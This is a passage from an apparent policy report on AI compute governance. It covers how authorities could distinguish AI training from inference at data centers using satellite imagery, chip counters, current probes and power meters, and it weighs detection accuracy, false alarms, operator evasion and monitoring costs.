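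The 30% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a single server can look erratic while a whole inference site looks steady. Server measurements are therefore a poor guide to the load a site puts on the grid, and the report's example curves for both training and inference come from such measurements.

Published measurements of whole sites don't yet test this. ERCOT found that power use at cloud computing data centers followed the daily pattern of demand, while power use at storage data centers was flatter, but it did not compare training with inference. *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads* (Yazdanpanah, 2025) reports swings of about 40 MW at a large load in July 2024 and about 50 MW in October 2024, without identifying the kind of computing. The October swings repeated about 23 times a second, far faster than a training step of several seconds, so power equipment may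 have caused them.

Even if training has a distinctive pattern, operators can change it. ERCOT staff members Zhang and Rose (2026) note in *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion* that power variations "can change with software". Microsoft smooths Fairwater's demand by running extra work during lulls, limiting the chips' power and storing energy on site.

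New grid rules could require such smoothing at every large computing site in Texas. ERCOT has proposed limiting changes in a large computing site's power to 10 MW within any five seconds (Zhang and Rose, 2026, *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion*). That is about 1.2% of the 824 MW of computing equipment at OpenAI's site in Abilene. A training site that met the limit would have a load curve much more like an inference site's, so an expected load curve is a poor basis for setting different thresholds.

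### What an outsider could check before opening

Outsiders can estimate a site's total capacity well before it opens. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations in satellite images, and checks them against air-quality permits, which sometimes include blueprints. Where it had another figure for comparison, its estimates from cooling equipment were 77% to 118% of that figure. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW, so the 50,000-chip sites in the example would be hard to hide. Amazon's standard buildings are one exception, because they can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious external cooling.

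None of these methods shows how the chips connect. From above, the site with one block and the site with 694 pods could look identical, with the same roof, cooling and substation. Links between campuses are also hard to see. Microsoft built some of its fiber network for the purpose but also reused cables it had bought years earlier, so there may be no construction to observe. Companies sometimes disclose the size of a block, as Microsoft did, because a large one attracts customers, but an operator that wanted to avoid a threshold would have no reason to disclose it.

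An authority would therefore need the operator's network plans and a way to confirm them. NERC's guideline distinguishes a facility "as designed" from one "as built", and defines a buildout schedule as a forecast of the facility's capacity over time. An AI notification rule could use the same terms. The operator would file the network design, including links to other campuses, with its first notice, and inspectors would compare it with the installed cables and switches before the site opened. The buildout schedule would list any later work to join separate blocks, and the operator would have to notify the authority before starting any such work that was not listed.

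## Checking declared use once a site is running

A higher threshold for inference sites is easier to defend if the authority would soon notice an operator starting to train at one. Building plans can't reveal that change, but instruments at a running site might. Training makes a chip's workload rise and fall in a characteristic way, which affects the chip's counters, the current it draws and the building's power use. Researchers studied all three in 2026, and their methods recognized ordinary training very reliably on up to eight chips. Nobody has published a test on a large inference site with real customers.

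### What the instruments read

| Instrument | What it reads | Readings per second in the studies | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters built into the chip | Utilization, memory use, power, temperature, clock speeds and data transfers | 1 | The operator, whose software collects the readings |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Current drawn by one chip | 200,000 to 10 million | Whoever installs it |
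| Meter for a rack or a site | Total power | At least 2 | Whoever installs it |

Training leaves a trace because it includes a backward pass, which inference does not. As a result, training on a token uses roughly three times as much energy as processing it in inference. Total energy use doesn't show which one a site is doing, though, because a chip that processes three times as many tokens in inference uses just as much energy.

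The timing of the work is more informative. After each backward pass in training, the software updates the model's parameters, which involves more data movement than multiplication. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the chip's current dips briefly during this update. In a large training run, thousands of chips also wait together while they exchange gradients, a shared rhythm that inference lacks. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this wait as a fall in power of about 30%, roughly once a second.

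### Recognizing training by its pattern

The broadest experiment used only counters that Nvidia chips already have. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data center chip. They built a classifier from 1,404 recordings of training, inference and other work, such as rendering and scientific simulation. They had disguised the training in nearly half of the training recordings.

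The classifier was correct on 98.2% of 30-second segments. It identified 98.9% of training segments and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Its accuracy on undisguised work was also above 99% each time Rahman and Tajdari tested it on a chip model they had left out of its examples. An authority might therefore not need new examples for each generation of Nvidia chips.

The classifier was less reliable at detecting training under unfamiliar disguises. In the most difficult tests, where the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, it detected between 43% and 87% of the training. Detection rose to 100% once the classifier had examples of the same disguise, so an authority would have to keep collecting examples as operators tried new methods.

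For a notification rule, the choice of inference workloads may be a more serious weakness. Rahman and Tajdari did not record a service with many simultaneous users, which is what commercial inference sites mainly run. They also tested only Nvidia chips, although Anthropic also trains and serves its models on chips from Google and Amazon.

Gargiulo and Kulp got similar accuracy from electric current alone. They clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models it had no examples of.

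Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 examples of disguised training. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of the four disguises, even without examples of that disguise. Under the fourth, it detected between 48% and 88%. Adding a check for the dip in current during parameter updates raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Their inference recordings, however, covered only the processing of prompts, not the generation of answers. The classifier's high accuracy in one laboratory also may not carry over to another. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran two published versions of it on new recordings from the same type of chip. One version labeled all of the prompt processing as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one run of hidden training.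 Kimpson used a different model and sampling rate, so these results are not fair estimates of the classifier's usual error rate.

### Recognizing anything undeclared

Kimpson's method does not need examples of training. Inspectors record the work the operator declared, and a monitor later flags anything that looks different. Scher and Thiergart suggested this approach in 2024. They thought classifying workloads from power readings would be hard against a state determined to evade detection, but more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code.

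Kimpson made 23.4 hours of electrical current recordings on one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was processing prompts, generating text and sitting idle. On the test day, Kimpson inserted 192 training episodes, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, into declared inference. The recording cut four short. The monitor detected all of the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

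The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only 28 minutes of that time. It raised no alarms during those 28 minutes, though such a short test can't rule out a rate as high as six false alarms an hour.

An alarm from this monitor means the chip did something undeclared, which need not be training. Non-AI work set it off almost continuously. The monitor also flagged all prompt processing when Kimpson left that activity out of the baseline recording. With baselines from a single day, it flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days. A company that serves dozens of models and updates them often would need many recordings and would have to revise them frequently. Kimpson did not test the method under those conditions.

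The method also depends on recording a baseline while no training is running. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal. In Kimpson's tests, even a small amount of training in the baseline could make the monitor miss hidden training without raising extra alarms on declared work, so inspectors would have no sign of a problem. They would have to supervise the recording and later check that the monitor responds to known training. That check can also mislead, because one weakened monitor still flagged ordinary training but missed hidden training.

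### How many false alarms to expect

Rahman and Tajdari's error rate of 3.06% seems low, but it produces many alarms when nearly all of the work is honest. It applies to each 30-second reading rather than to a whole job:

- One reading from each of 1,000 honest inference runs: 1,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 31 false alarms
- One chip for a day: 2,880 readings × 0.0306 ≈ 88 false alarms
- 100,000 chips for a day: about 8.8 million false alarms

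Most alarms would also be wrong. If 10 of 1,000 readings came from training, the classifier would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 30, so only a quarter of its alarms would be correct. In the study, 97% of alarms were correct, largely because more than half of the recordings contained training.

An authority could respond only to repeated alarms. If errors were independent and a chip had to be flagged in five readings in a row, the result would be:

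- Chance that all five are wrong: 0.0306⁵ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸
- 100,000 chips × 576 groups of five a day × 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 1.5 false alarms a day

The classifier would still flag about 95% of real training under this rule. But its errors are unlikely to be independent, because if it mistakes an honestly declared workload for training once, it will probably do so every time that workload runs. Repeated readings reduce random errors but not these repeated ones. An authority would need to find out which honestly declared workloads at a site the classifier wrongly flags, and adjust the classifier before relying on it.

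Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only after flagging three of five consecutive readings. Even so, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to more than 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 chips. The authority would have to look for many chips raising alarms together, as they would during a large training run. That rule seems sensible, but none of the three chip-level experiments tested it on thousands of chips.

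### From one chip to 100,000

A large training run might be easier to detect than a small one. On a single A100 training a model, the cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, because the chip had no others to wait for. When thousands of chips pause together, the change is far larger and could show up on a meter for the whole site.

Kimpson and colleagues tested this on simulated power readings. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run. The method needed only two meter readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Combining a full day of recordings reduced false alarms to three in 2,000 simulated days. The most effective disguise they tested hid training for a day in 13% of runs, but in a small experiment it required 93% more computation to train an equally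 good model.

These results depend on how realistic the simulation is. Its model of training uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real site. They also looked for cycles that repeat between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second. Llama 3.1's training took 6.2 seconds a step, or 0.16 cycles a second, which is below that range. Kimpson and colleagues say inspectors could search for slower cycles with longer recordings.

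The method must also detect a run that uses only part of a site. In the simulations, it succeeded when the main run accounted for as little as a fifth of the AI load. The simulations did not test a share as small as a tenth, but a tenth of a site with 100,000 H100s could still complete 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

The method could also give wrong results at sites that declared their use honestly. Some inference jobs process large batches in a regular cycle, which can produce power readings that look like training. Equipment that smooths a site's power draw can make training look like inference by hiding its cycle. Microsoft already uses such equipment at Fairwater, and the limits proposed for the Texas grid would make it more common. Inspectors could put their meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips, but this is harder if the equipment is inside the racks.

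Even a perfect meter would not show how much computation a site had done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work an energy total could fail to reveal, using measurements from A100s. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the chips could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. Under the strictest conditions they considered, which included rerunning the declared work to measure its energy use, it fell to 5.9%. If the same fraction applied to 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could still reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days:

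- 0.059 × 100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 5.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s
- 10^25 ÷ (5.8 × 10^18) ≈ 1.7 million seconds, or 20 days

Energy totals are therefore a poor substitute for methods that look for the pattern of training. But those methods miss a site that only generates attempts for reinforcement learning done elsewhere, because it never runs a backward pass.

### Who must control the instruments

Chip counters add little cost because they already exist, but the operator's software collects the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could forge readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the operator cannot alter the readings, the reports sent to the authority or the monitoring software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one part of a solution, in which each chip signs its measurements with a private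 key so that the authority can confirm which chip a report came from. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are secure enough for an international agreement, noting that researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips.

The problem is smaller when a cloud company monitors its own customers, because a customer that rents chips normally has no control over the host system that collects the readings. The company could therefore use counters to check whether a customer that declared inference had begun training, provided the authority trusted the company.

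If the operator might cheat, the authority needs its own probes or meters. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides examine the design and that inspectors regularly check a random sample of devices for tampering. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, since a meter would miss any chips that draw power from elsewhere.

### A higher threshold in exchange for monitoring

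One option is to let inference operators choose. An operator planning a site above the ordinary threshold could file a full notice before building. Or it could submit a short registration and accept monitoring from opening day. It would then have to file a full notice only if the site exceeded a higher threshold. Inspectors would use the registration to learn where to install their meters.

Faster detection would raise the largest size that is safe under the timing rule. If monitoring revealed training within a day and the authority could stop it within another 30, the limit would be:

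- 10^26 FLOP: 10^26 ÷ (0.40 × 31 days) ≈ 9.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 94,000 H100s
- 10^25 FLOP: about 9,400 H100s

With quarterly reports, the limit for a run of 10^26 FLOP was about 24,000. Monitoring could therefore justify a much higher threshold if the authority is mainly concerned about runs of that size, but not one above 10,000 if it is concerned about runs of 10^25 FLOP. Detecting training in three seconds instead of a day would raise the limit for the larger run only to about 97,500, because nearly all of the remaining delay is the authority's response.

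An authority therefore needs to plan its response to ambiguous evidence as carefully as its instruments. Baker and colleagues suggest that it first ask the operator for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious chips more closely, and use more intrusive inspections if doubts remain. In an extreme case, it could require the operator to switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. A rule could set a deadline for each step and withdraw the higher threshold from operators that refuse to cooperate.

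Cost is a serious objection. Baker and colleagues think that measuring precisely might require a sensor for every chip, or millions worldwide. One sensor per rack would be less precise, but a site with 100,000 chips in racks of 72 would need only about 1,400. If the simulated results hold up in practice, a few ordinary meters could cover the whole site. Even those meters would probably cost an operator more than the paperwork they saved under a rule like the Commerce proposal. Operators would have a reason to accept monitoring only if a full notice brought heavier duties, such as a long wait before opening.

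Companies may also worry that monitoring could expose their secrets. Counters don't read a model's parameters or customers' text, but detailed electrical measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that recovered the structure and parameters of neural networks from physical signals. Slower measurements should reveal less, and Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was still 95% accurate with about 38,000 readings a second instead of 10 million. Baker and colleagues also suggest keeping the devices off the internet and having inspectors read the logs on site, under the operator's supervision. The operator could examine a random sample of the devices for hidden functions.

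None of these instruments can take a reading before a site opens, when notification is most useful. An operator could promise to accept monitoring, build the site and then refuse to let inspectors in. The authority could reduce this risk by requiring the registration when the operator orders its chips and having inspectors install the meters before anyone switches the chips on. An operator that opened a site without the meters would count as having failed to file a full notice. The authority would still get some early warning, but less information than a full notice would provide. Kimpson's method would leave a further gap after opening, because inspectors need several days of honest operation to record a baseline. They would have to supervise the site closely during those days or rely on a classifier built elsewhere.
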